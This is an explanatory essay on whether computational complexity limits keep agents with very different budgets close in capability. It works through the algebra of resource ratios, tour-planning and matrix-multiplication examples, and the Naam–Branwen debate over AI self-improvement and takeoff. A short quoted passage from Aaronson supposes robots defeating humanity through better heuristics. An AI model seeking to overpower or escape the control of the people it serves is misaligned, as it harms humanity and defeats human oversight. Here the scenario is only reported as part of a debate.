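# Whether asymptotic computational limits matter for agents with very different resources

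## What asymptotic limits say, and what it means to differ in resources

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, and how fast those requirements grow as the problem gets bigger. For many practical problems, they grow so steeply that making an easy instance a few times larger puts it out of reach. Asymptotic limits describe this growth as the problem size increases without end. People have drawn opposite conclusions about what these limits imply for two agents with very different computing power.

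Suppose two agents must each plan the shortest tour that visits every city in a set once and returns to the start, and one agent has a million times the computing power of the other. The more powerful agent can handle far fewer than a million times as many cities, because the number of possible orders grows much faster than the number of cities. There are up to n! orders for n cities (n factorial, or 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n), so adding a 21st city to a list of 20 multiplies the number of orders by 21. How many more cities the more powerful agent can handle depends on the method the agents use and on whether they need the very shortest tour.

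### Cost functions, bounds and cases

The instance size, written n, is the length of the particular problem that an agent has to solve, such as the number of cities in a tour, variables in a formula or bits in a key. For problems about whole numbers, the size is the number of digits, not the value of the number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of a 60-digit binary numeral, which stands for a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. The work of finding a factor of such a number by trying every smaller number in turn doubles with each extra digit.

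A cost function gives the number of basic steps a method needs as a function of the input size n. Computer scientists compare cost functions with big-O notation, which keeps only the order of growth. A cost function g(n) is O(f(n)) if there are a constant c and a size n₀ such that g(n) is less than c·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀. For example, a method that takes 3n² + 50n steps is O(n²) because this number is less than 4n² whenever n exceeds 50.

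Any method that solves a problem gives an upper bound on the number of steps needed to solve it. Listing every tour gives O(n!) for the problem of the two planners, which computer scientists call the travelling salesman problem. In 1962 Richard Bellman lowered this to O(2ⁿ·n²) with dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and reuses the stored answer. Upper bounds are still falling. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-found method for multiplying two n × n matrices in n^(2.25+ε) steps, where ε can be as small as one likes.

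A lower bound is a proof that every possible method needs at least a stated amount of resources. For example, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n² steps, because the answer has n² entries to write down. Strong lower bounds are much harder to prove than upper bounds, since the proof has to cover algorithms that nobody has thought of.

The step counts above are for the worst case, meaning the hardest instance of each size. The average case is the expected number of steps on instances that follow a stated distribution. Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, takes on the order of n² steps at worst, while merge sort never needs more than the order of n·log(n). *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, points out that quicksort is still usually faster. The essay adds that an adversary who chooses the inputs can force quicksort into its worst case. An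 average-case figure is therefore reliable only to the extent that the actual instances follow the assumed distribution.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources that the best possible method needs. The standard classes contain yes-or-no questions.

P is the class of problems that some method solves in a number of steps no greater than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. One such problem is deciding whether two whole numbers have a common divisor larger than 1. Euclid's algorithm does this by taking remainders repeatedly, at most about five per decimal digit, so a pair of 400-digit numbers needs no more than 2,000 remainders. Theorists have used membership in P as their working definition of a feasible problem since the 1960s, when Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds independently proposed it. Part of the appeal is that the same problems remain solvable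 in polynomial time across a very wide range of machine models, an observation that Princeton's *6.6 Intractability* attributes to Cobham and Edmonds. Quantum computers may be an exception, because they could factor whole numbers in polynomial time and no known method for an ordinary computer does.

NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a machine can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a given set of cities has a tour no longer than 5,000 kilometres. Finding such a tour may be hard, but anyone given one can check it by adding up the distances. P lies inside NP because a machine that can solve a problem in polynomial time doesn't need a certificate.

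A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard. NP-hard problems that are also in NP are called NP-complete, and either all of them have fast methods or none do. There are tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, according to Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

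PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. This limit is generous because a machine can reuse memory but not time. An example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in a version of Go that is played on an n × n board and ends after n² moves. A program can follow one line of play to its end, erase it from memory and start on the next. EXP is the class of problems that a machine can solve in a number of steps that is exponential in a polynomial of n. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) gives the example of checkers on an n × n board, which J. M. Robson showed in 1984 to be among the hardest problems in the class.

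P lies within NP, NP within PSPACE, and PSPACE within EXP. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 that if one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, some problems are solvable within the first but not the second. It follows that P and EXP differ, and that no polynomial-time method for n × n checkers exists. At least one of NP, PSPACE and EXP must therefore contain problems that the class before it does not, but nobody has proved which, because no other two classes in the chain have been proved to differ.

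P ≠ NP, the most famous of these conjectures, was still unproved in early December 2026. The nearest result so far is a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic released in November 2026. VP ≠ VNP is the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) called the result the most important in complexity that year.

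The hardness of the travelling salesman problem is thus a conjecture, widely believed and relied on but not proved. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow defended the field's reliance on such beliefs because it lacks the tools to prove strong lower bounds. He granted that some of the assumptions were shaky, but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon. OpenAI's October 2026 release included a proof of one of his examples, the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain constraint problems. Another of his examples, a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has since been refuted. The basic form of the hypothesis holds that satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, takes at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case for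 some fixed ε above zero. An algorithm has now refuted the basic form, and therefore also the strong form, which implies it.

The refutation does not settle P versus NP, because a running time can grow more slowly than every such exponential and still faster than every polynomial. It also seems unlikely to help much in practice. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the conflict-driven search that existing satisfiability programs use. An algorithm with a better growth rate can still be slower in practice, because big-O notation discards constant factors.

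### What the notation leaves out

Big-O notation ignores constant factors, the multipliers in front of a function, because its definition allows any constant c. This omission is decisive when comparing two agents, because an asymptotic limit alone cannot distinguish machines that differ only in speed. If two machines use the same method and one is a million times faster, their running times differ by a factor of a million at every input size, but both have the same order of growth.

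The definition also sets no condition on sizes below n₀. A method that takes n³/1000 steps is not O(n²), yet it takes fewer steps than an n² method for every n below 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives more extreme cases. A method that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰·n steps counts as polynomial, although no computer could finish it even for n = 1. A method that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps counts as exponential, although it takes fewer than n² steps until n reaches about 51 million. Such cases are rare among problems that people care about. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, further work has brought the multiplier below 1,000 and the exponent below 7 for all but very few problems in P.

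Ordinary checkers is another example of the same omission. The standard board has 64 squares and a finite number of positions, so there is no growth to describe, and Fortnow remarks that the question of its complexity is not interesting. The theorem about n × n checkers concerns the infinite family of boards and does not settle how well anyone can play on the standard one.

A cost function also leaves out the value of a solution, because it counts only the steps needed to reach one. A tour that is one per cent shorter makes little difference to a tourist, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that it could give a shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent a major advantage over competitors.

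### Budgets and the resource ratio

Asymptotic notation ignores the difference between a large computer and a small one, so comparing agents requires other quantities. An agent's budget is the total number of basic steps it can perform, given its hardware, energy and time. The largest solvable size is the greatest n for which the number of steps required is within that budget. The resource ratio, R, is the strong agent's budget divided by the weak agent's. "Strong" and "weak" refer only to budget, and the weak agent may well be better at mathematics. The pair might be a data centre and a laptop, or one company at two dates ten years apart.

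A budget is roughly the product of processor speed, number of processors and running time. An agent with a thousand times as many processors, each ten times as fast, and a hundred times as long to run them has an R of one million. Energy also limits the budget, because every step uses some, and an agent may not have enough power to run all its processors.

R is not the only thing that matters, partly because extra processors help only where the work can be divided. Checking tours is easy to divide, since each processor can take the tours that begin with a different pair of cities. Some tasks in P seem inherently sequential, such as computing the output of a logic circuit in which each gate depends on the one before, though this too is a conjecture. On such a task, a thousand processors may finish hardly sooner than one.

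An agent can also run out of memory before it runs out of steps. Bellman's method stores on the order of n·2ⁿ intermediate results, which is about 44 trillion entries for 40 cities. Ignoring constant factors, a machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second would finish the steps in under two seconds. An agent that could perform that many steps but had little memory could not use the method at that size.

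Having more resources is also different from having a better method. The budget depends on the agent and the number of steps depends on the method, so an agent can have an advantage in one without the other. For 20 cities, listing every tour takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ steps, while Bellman's method takes about 4.2 × 10⁸. A weak agent that uses Bellman's method would therefore finish several thousand times sooner than a strong agent that is a million times faster but lists every tour. Isolating the effect of R requires assuming that both agents use the same method. The distinction between budget and method is not perfectly sharp, because careful programming can speed up a method by a large constant factor without changing its order of growth. Such a gain counts towards the method if it comes from the program, and towards the budget if it comes from a faster chip.

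People disagree about what asymptotic limits imply for two agents with a large R between them. The writer Ramez Naam, arguing against a sudden rise of superintelligent machines, has said that the limits bind all agents alike, so the gap between strong and weak stays small. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, with support from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, argues that the limits leave entirely open who outperforms whom, because a limit on all computation, human or electronic, does not determine how far below it any particular agent is.

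## The argument that hard problems keep strong and weak agents close

Writers who expect hardness to hold back powerful agents usually make the case in a few sentences and leave some of the steps unstated. Gwern Branwen filled in those steps in *Complexity no Bar to AI* in order to dispute them. Branwen grants that the resulting argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows if all the premises are true. These are its five main premises, each with what it would need in order to be true:

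1. Most tasks that matter to an agent are computationally hard. Branwen's examples include route planning, theorem proving, training neural networks and playing Go. The known hardness results mostly concern exact answers to the worst instances of a general problem. The premise therefore needs the instances that agents actually meet to be hard as well, and it needs approximate answers to be hard to find or of little use. Many large routing and planning problems fail this test.
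2. Agents can solve hard tasks only at small sizes. This needs a cost function that is already steep at the sizes people care about. A proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough, because it would rule out polynomial-time methods without showing at what size the slower ones become useless.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than the others. Small sizes alone do not guarantee this, since 20 cities and 40 cities are both small but one is double the other. The cost has to rise so fast that even a large R adds little, and the agents have to use much the same method.
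4. Slightly larger solutions earn only slightly more. This needs rewards that rise smoothly with the size of the problem solved. It fails in a race or an auction, where a narrow lead can take the whole prize.
5. Small gains stay small over time. This needs agents that cannot build on their gains. A company that reinvests a slightly higher profit every year is a counterexample.

Branwen says the argument also assumes that if each AI has only small effects, all AIs together do too. His counterexample is a computer emulation of a human brain. It might solve no larger problem instances than a person can, but billions of copies would still transform the economy.

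Because the conclusion depends on every premise, Branwen treats the failure of any one of them as fatal. But a failed premise defeats only this argument and leaves its conclusion open, since strong and weak agents might stay close for reasons that have little to do with hardness, such as the time that experiments take. In a related debate, the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that predictions of rapid self-improvement rest on undersupported assumptions about growth.

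### Versions of the argument

Nathan Myhrvold, a technologist, argued that computers would not put mathematicians out of work because some problems remain hard for machines. In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* (2018), he pointed out that NASA once employed people to do calculations by hand. Machines have since become about a billion times more capable, yet NASA's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists far outnumber the human computers of the 1960s. Myhrvold attributed this to each gain in computing power opening up a new class of problems that people had to work out how to program. Theorists have proved that some problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so he concluded that, at least for now, people who push that boundary "need never fear for lack of work".

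The proofs that Myhrvold appealed to apply to every method, including people working with pencil and paper, so they don't by themselves show that any work will remain human. Branwen notes that chess and Go, Myhrvold's examples of superhuman play, are hard in the same sense as the mathematics Myhrvold expected to stay out of AI's reach. The results that AI found in autumn 2026, such as OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices, are also the kind of work Myhrvold expected people to keep.

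In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson explains how people can do mathematics at all if it is so hard. He says human mathematics is hit-or-miss and relies on heuristics from a billion years of evolution and a few thousand years of mathematical ideas, and that mathematicians don't normally care about arbitrary questions. Nothing in this explanation depends on brains in particular. Aaronson also observes that people who ask for optimal solutions often run into the hard instances, which supports the first premise for tasks that require the best answer.

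A narrower version of the argument concerns an AI that redesigns its own hardware and software. This work involves NP-hard problems. Designing circuit boards involves variants of the travelling salesman problem, and managing a program's memory involves graph colouring, which means giving linked items different colours while using as few colours as possible. The AI would face these problems in every generation, so its gains might shrink quickly. But human engineers face them too, and chips still improved for decades because a good layout is usually enough. This version therefore holds only if further improvement depends on getting close to the optimum.

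In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams (2026) argues that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to prove theorems about it, whereas hardness has an exact meaning. Results about hardness apply to any solver, however clever. In his view, naturally occurring hard problems would therefore constrain a superintelligence just as they constrain people, and engineers could use hard problems to build further obstacles, as cryptographers do. Adams concludes that anyone proposing extreme measures against AI should first offer a formal theory at least as stringent as complexity theory. He acknowledges that P ≠ NP is unproved and that he has no exact translation of cryptography into AI safety.

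Adams's claim does not require all of the argument's premises. He denies that any agent could have godlike powers of computation, and this could be true however large the gap between two agents. If a strong agent could solve instances a thousand times larger than a weak agent could, hard problems would still limit both, but at very different instance sizes.

### Naam's model of self-improvement

In two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, Ramez Naam applied the argument to AI systems that design their own successors. He argued against the idea of a hard takeoff, in which each AI designs a smarter one in less time than the last, until the newest is far beyond human intelligence. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he objected that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than linearly. His main example was computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions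 of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet the exact equations are still intractable for systems with more than a few electrons. Even with the fastest and least accurate approximate methods, the computation required grows as the square of the system's size.

Naam then supposes, by analogy, that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. Complexity theory has no theorem about how hard it is to design minds, and Naam squares a level of intelligence rather than an instance size.

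The original post considered an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it, so the team has level 1 and the AI has level 2. Suppose that a designer of level x can do x units of work, and that a mind of level y takes y² units to design. The AI can do 2 units of work, so the best mind it can design has level √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70 per cent of its own level. However, the same rule would have prevented the team from building the AI, because the team could do only 1 unit of work and a mind of level 2 takes 4.

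In Naam's updated version of the post, the AI instead designs a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, the successor manages a further 19 per cent, and the gains keep shrinking, so that intelligence doubles in total. These figures follow from an assumption in a chart that Paul Baumbart, one of Naam's readers, made to explore the argument. Baumbart defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, and assumes that an entity of level 1 can create one of level 2.

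Designing a mind of level 2 takes 2² = 4 units of work, so a designer must be able to do 4 units for each level of its own intelligence. A designer of level x can therefore do 4x units and design a mind of level √(4x). The first AI, at level 2, can do 8 units and design a successor of level 2.83, a gain of 41 per cent. That successor can do 11.3 units and design a mind of level 3.36, a gain of 19 per cent. The levels approach 4, where a designer can do 16 units, exactly enough to design another mind of level 4.

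The ceiling depends heavily on the exponent. If difficulty grows as the level raised to a power k, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 2^(k/(k−1)), which is about 2.8 when k is 3, 4 when k is 2, and 2,048 when k is 1.1. Progress levels off for every k above 1, which is Naam's point, but when k is 1.1 it does so at about a thousand times the level of the first AI.

### Copies, hardware and time

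Branwen objects that an AI would never have to accept a successor 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, because it could easily copy itself. The objection doesn't apply to the updated figures, in which no successor is less intelligent than its designer. But these figures still count the work of designing the whole new mind, as if each designer had to start from scratch.

Suppose instead that each designer starts from a copy of itself and only has to do the work of improving it. Going from level x to level y then takes y² − x² units of work, so a designer at level x with 4x units available reaches level √(x² + 4x). There is no longer a ceiling, and after the first few generations each new mind is a little under 2 levels above the last. The percentage gain keeps shrinking, though, so this isn't a takeoff either.

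Branwen also objects that the model assumes a fixed amount of computation. Under the same relationship, each doubling of intelligence takes steeply more computation, but an agent that can acquire more hardware may be able to supply it. Naam acknowledged in his second post that the curves leave out new hardware that becomes available over time, although he did count any hardware the AI designs for itself. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise lists more computing power among the things an AI could invest in, along with faster computers and better algorithms.

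Extra hardware has a large effect even if every mind has to start from nothing. The table below gives each generation's level under quadratic difficulty. The last column assumes that the available hardware doubles in each generation and that the work a designer can do doubles with it.

| Generation | From nothing, fixed hardware | From a copy, fixed hardware | From nothing, doubling hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
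| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 16 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 19.7 | 2,048 |

By the tenth generation, the last column requires 1,024 times the original hardware. Energy and manufacturing determine whether an agent could obtain that much.

Naam also offers evidence from companies. Intel uses tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. This loop has not produced a takeoff, and the time each doubling takes has stayed roughly constant. But a constant doubling time means exponential growth, whereas Naam's model predicts gains that shrink towards nothing. The industry's growing budget may explain the difference. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, notes that the doublings have required increasing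 amounts of labour and capital.

The model counts generations, not years, so it cannot show how fast any of this would happen. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), the novelist William Hertling agreed with Naam that a hard takeoff was unlikely, partly because tests take time. He imagined an AI that needs 10,000 computers to run and tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes 12 hours to train and test, and the AI has no spare computers to test several at once, one round of improvements takes 1.4 years.

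Hertling still expected AI to change the world, because hardware was improving about a hundredfold per decade. An AI that first needed 10,000 computers would need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. Ten thousand computers could then run 10,000 copies of it, or one copy up to 10,000 times faster. On this view, AI could change the world without any single copy becoming better at designing minds.

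*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* supports part of Naam's conclusion. It shows that growth in discrete generations can become infinite in finite time only if the generations shorten towards zero quickly enough, which it describes as highly unlikely. It also points out that simply speeding up research tenfold would produce a decade of progress every year.

The paper also raises the difficulty that numbers for intelligence depend on the scale. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Adams's complaint that intelligence has no technical definition therefore applies to Naam's model as well as to predictions of superintelligence. Baumbart's definition does fix a scale, but doubling the ability to do AI research need not double anything else.

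Branwen also rejects Naam's test of whether an AI reaches "escape velocity". Branwen argues that the important point for I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Vernor Vinge, who wrote about a coming singularity in 1993, was that intelligence would stop growing somewhere above the human level. Neither claimed that it would have to grow forever.

### The case that complexity theory sets no practical bound

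P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as well as computers. In a passage that Branwen quotes, Aaronson draws on this point to argue that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem in polynomial time. They would only need to be smarter than people, with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. Aaronson adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but would not guarantee one.

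Branwen uses animal brains to argue that steeply diminishing returns can still leave a large gap between strong and weak agents. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's, and each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before. Yet humans have changed the planet far more than cats have. The comparison does not isolate the effect of resources, because human and cat brains are also organised differently.

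*10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or human capabilities. Hardness results concern methods that must work on every instance of a problem, the post argues, while an agent facing one particular instance may be able to exploit a regularity in it, accept an approximate answer, or avoid the problem altogether. One commenter objected that approximations introduce uncertainty, which accumulates over a long plan. The post's author conceded in the comments that even a superintelligence could probably not break some cryptographic algorithms, but doubted that this would limit it much in practice.

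A complexity theorist who posts as lazygraduatestudent partly disagreed with Branwen in an online discussion around 2016. The theorist accepted the objections about constant factors, worst cases and unproved assumptions, but argued that many problems are hard in practice and that there are also theoretical reasons to expect them to be hard. One example was working out who wins, and by how much, from a random Go position, which even a quantum computer made from the whole galaxy might not manage. An AI could still beat human players decisively, because they can't solve Go either.

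Predicting chaotic systems may be another such problem. Branwen replied that people can plan around the weather as far as they can predict it, and could perhaps control the rest. The theorist answered that a Go position is intractable but not unstable, so control would not always help. Branwen responded that Go boards do not come up naturally.

The theorist also thought that designing minds might be hard enough to rule out a rapid takeoff. If people took 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as a human, that AI might need 100 years to improve its own design by a factor of two, even with far more computing power. The theorist therefore agreed with Naam about the pace of self-improvement, but without relying on Naam's model.

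The two also disagreed about whether a superintelligence would differ from people only in speed. The theorist suggested thinking of it as a very fast human rather than a god. All sufficiently powerful computers can simulate one another, though sometimes very slowly, and by analogy all sufficiently smart agents might be able to understand one another. A person with pencil and paper could beat a chess program, given perhaps a million years to think. Branwen replied that such a person would effectively be running a stronger chess program by hand, using more time and memory than any real person has. He also argued that humans think of things that a chimpanzee never would, however fast it thought. The theorist admitted that the argument was only an analogy, and added that Branwen had no foolproof evidence either.

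## How much larger a problem a larger budget can solve

The third premise of the argument is that the best agent solves only slightly larger instances than the others. Simple algebra can test it. Let n be the largest size the weak agent can solve and n′ the largest the strong agent can solve. Suppose both use the same method, and let f give the number of steps it takes on an instance of a given size. The strong agent can take R times as many steps, so f(n′) = R·f(n). Finding n′ means inverting f, or working back from a number of steps to a size.

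If the cost is polynomial, c·nᵏ, the equation becomes c·(n′)ᵏ = R·c·nᵏ. The constant factor c cancels, and taking the k-th root of both sides gives

n′ = R^(1/k) · n.

A larger budget multiplies the size of the largest problem an agent can solve. When the computation required grows with the square of the problem's size (k = 2), an agent with a million times the budget can solve a problem a thousand times larger.

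If the cost is exponential, c·bⁿ, dividing both sides by c·bⁿ leaves b^(n′ − n) = R. Taking logarithms gives

n′ = n + log R / log b.

Here the larger budget only adds a fixed number of items to the size of problem that can be solved, whether the weak agent can manage 20 items or 20,000. With factorial growth, the number added depends on the starting size, because each extra item multiplies the computation required by a larger factor than the one before. The last row of the table therefore assumes that the weak agent can manage 20 items.

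| Cost function | R = a thousand | R = a million | R = a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| n (linear) | × 1,000 | × 1 million | × 1 trillion |
| n² (quadratic) | × 32 | × 1,000 | × 1 million |
| n³ (cubic) | × 10 | × 100 | × 10,000 |
| 1.3ⁿ | + 26 | + 53 | + 105 |
| 2ⁿ | + 10 | + 20 | + 40 |
| n! (from n = 20) | + 2 | + 4 | + 8 |

When the number of steps grows factorially, the gain also shrinks as the instances get larger. If the weak agent could already handle 100 items, a million times the budget would add only two.

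### The two tour planners

Suppose the two planners from the opening example list every tour. If the weaker one can just finish 20 cities, the other, with a million times the computing power, can finish 24. Both can do better with Bellman's method, which Michael Held and Richard Karp found independently in 1962. The method works because the cities at the beginning of the best tour must themselves be in the best order, or else reordering them would shorten the whole tour (Dallant and Kozma, 2026, *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems*).

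For every set of cities and every possible last city in that set, the method therefore stores the length of the shortest path that starts at home, visits every city in the set and ends at that last city. It works up from small sets to large ones, and finds each new length by trying every possible second-to-last city. There are 2ⁿ sets, up to n last cities and up to n second-to-last cities, so the method takes about n²·2ⁿ steps.

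A planner with just enough budget to solve 20 cities this way can run about 4.2 × 10⁸ steps. A planner with a million times that budget can solve 38 cities, which take 4.0 × 10¹⁴ steps, but not 39, which take 8.4 × 10¹⁴. The gain is 18 cities rather than the 20 in the table because the n² factor also grows.

The stronger planner may run out of memory before it runs out of steps. The method stores about 21 million entries for 20 cities and 10 trillion for 38, and Dallant and Kozma consider exponential memory a greater practical obstacle than exponential time. A planner with a million times the steps but only a thousand times the memory could handle at most 29 cities. Another method, by Yuri Gurevich and Saharon Shelah, needs only polynomial memory, but it takes about 4ⁿ steps, so a planner with a million times the steps could handle only 10 more cities.

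### Why the base matters

If solving an instance of size n takes c·bⁿ steps, an agent with a budget of B steps can solve instances up to size log(B/c)/log b. Each doubling of the budget, such as from more hardware, adds 1/log₂(b) to that size, which is one item when b is 2 and about 2.6 when b is 1.3. A better method that lowers the base from b to b′ and leaves c unchanged instead multiplies the size by log b/log b′.

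For the general tour problem, nobody has found a method for ordinary computers with a base below 2, according to Miyamoto (2026), in *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More*. Stoian (2024), in *TSP Escapes the $O(2^n n^2)$ Curse*, made the first improvement on n²·2ⁿ in sixty years, dividing the running time by a slowly growing factor but leaving the base at 2. Such an improvement has the same effect as extra hardware, since dividing the running time by 1,000 adds the same ten cities as multiplying the computing budget by 1,000. Lowering the base will probably take a new kind of method. Nederlof (2026), in *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"*, notes that researchers have proved that nothing faster exists in a mathematical model that captures much of dynamic programming.

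Some special cases have lower bases. Suppose that only some pairs of cities have a road between them, and the planners just need to know whether any tour along the roads exists. If all roads run both ways, a randomised method by Andreas Björklund solves this with a base of 1.657. Ignoring polynomial factors, a budget that is enough for 40 cities at base 2 is then enough for about 55. An agent that kept the old method would need about 30,000 times the hardware to match this. A budget that is enough for 100 cities at base 2 is enough for 137 with the better method, and matching that with hardware would take an R of well over 100 billion. If the roads are one-way, the best known base is 1.9133, and the same budget is enough for only about 7 per cent more cities than at base 2.

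Miyamoto's own result is a quantum algorithm for the general tour problem with a base of 1.70961. It would raise the largest solvable size by about 29 per cent if a step on a quantum computer took no longer than a step on an ordinary one. The algorithm also needs a large memory that the quantum computer can read at many addresses at once.

### Costs between polynomial and exponential

An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps grows faster than any polynomial but slower than any exponential. With R times the budget, an agent that could handle n items can handle n′ = (√n + log₂R)². A million times the budget therefore takes it from 400 items to about 1,600, or from 10,000 to about 14,400. The larger starting size gains more items, but the ratio of new size to old falls from 4 to 1.4.

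Finding the shortest tour through points on a flat map takes roughly this much computation, because the geometry rules out most of the possible orders. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can't be much easier if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed this conjecture in 1990. It is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the paper recommends it as a replacement because the stronger one is false.

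The refutation concerned 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which a formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, that each involve at most three variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in the new running time as a constant times n·log log n/√(log n). Because √(log n) grows so slowly, the running time remains very close to exponential.

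The Satisfiability Hypothesis implies that a much larger budget will let an agent solve only slightly larger 3-SAT problems. For any fixed ε above zero, it rules out a method that takes on the order of 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. Even with a method that took 2^(n^0.9) steps, which the hypothesis rules out, a million times the budget would take an agent only from 1,000 variables to 1,044, compared with 1,020 for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps.

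### When constants decide

The constant c cancelled in both formulas because the two agents ran the same program. A faster program or chip has the same effect as a larger budget, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* estimates the possible speed-up at several orders of magnitude. Each tenfold speed-up multiplies the largest solvable size by about 2.2 when the cost is n³, and adds about 3.3 to it when the cost is 2ⁿ.

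Constants in the exponent can matter even more. The computer scientist Alan Perlis joked that for every polynomial-time algorithm there was an exponential one that he "would rather run". An exponential method that takes 2^(n/100) steps, for example, is faster than one that takes n³ steps from n = 2 until n is about 3,500. At n = 1,000, it needs about a thousand steps, while the cubic method needs a billion.

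The size at which one method overtakes another is their crossover point, and two agents may have budgets on opposite sides of it. With a billion steps, a weak agent can solve instances up to size 1,000 by the cubic method and 2,990 by the exponential one. With a million times as many steps, a strong agent can reach 100,000 by the cubic method and only 4,980 by the exponential one. The weak agent should therefore use the exponential method and the strong agent the cubic one, which makes the strong agent's best size about 33 times the weak agent's. Neither row of a table like the one above gives this ratio, because each row assumes that both agents use the same method.

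### Advantages that begin at impossible sizes

Some algorithms are called "galactic" because their crossover points are so large that nobody will ever reach them. The best-known examples multiply matrices. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. With each matrix divided into four blocks, it takes eight block multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method recursively to the blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂7, or about 2.81.

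The matrix multiplication exponent has since fallen much further. According to Li (2026), *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered it to below 2.3755 in 1990, more than three decades of refinements brought it to 2.371177, and OpenAI then lowered it to 2.25. In theory, this makes a large difference to a strong agent. A million times the budget multiplies the largest solvable size by 100 at an exponent of 3, by 137 at 2.81 and by 464 at 2.25.

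Only the first two figures are useful in practice. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, knew of no implementation of the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors, because the constants are too large. If one method takes c₁·n^(k₁) steps and a second takes c₂·n^(k₂), where k₂ is smaller than k₁ but c₂ is larger than c₁, the second is faster only when n exceeds (c₂/c₁)^(1/(k₁ − k₂)). This threshold is enormous when the exponents are very close. The refinements since 1990 lowered the exponent by about 0.0043. If the refined method's constant were twice the original's, it would be faster only for matrices with more than 10⁶⁹ rows.

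OpenAI's exponent is even further from use. Its proof shows that suitable methods must exist but, as Xie (2026) notes in *What the Machine Invented*, doesn't provide one. Pass (2026) then constructed an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, but describes it as galactic. Practical progress is much slower. In *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication*, Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood (2026) lowered the exponent of a method based on 6 × 6 matrices from 2.8075 to 2.8016 while keeping the constant reasonable. When R is one million, the lower exponent raises the multiple from 137 to 139.

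The new 3-SAT algorithms need even larger inputs to beat earlier methods. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that, even after several improvements, Anthropic's version overtakes the best earlier methods at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses for formulas with as many clauses as variables. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, the crossover is at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that its version tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

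Better programming won't make these numbers attainable. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of K nodes and saves work by merging groups of them. To beat the earlier methods on general formulas, it has to reduce the exponent to about a ten-thousandth of the exponent for exhaustive search on the network. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can reduce it below 1/log₂K of the exhaustive-search exponent, so K must have thousands of digits. By a similar estimate, no algorithm in the class could help with general formulas of fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

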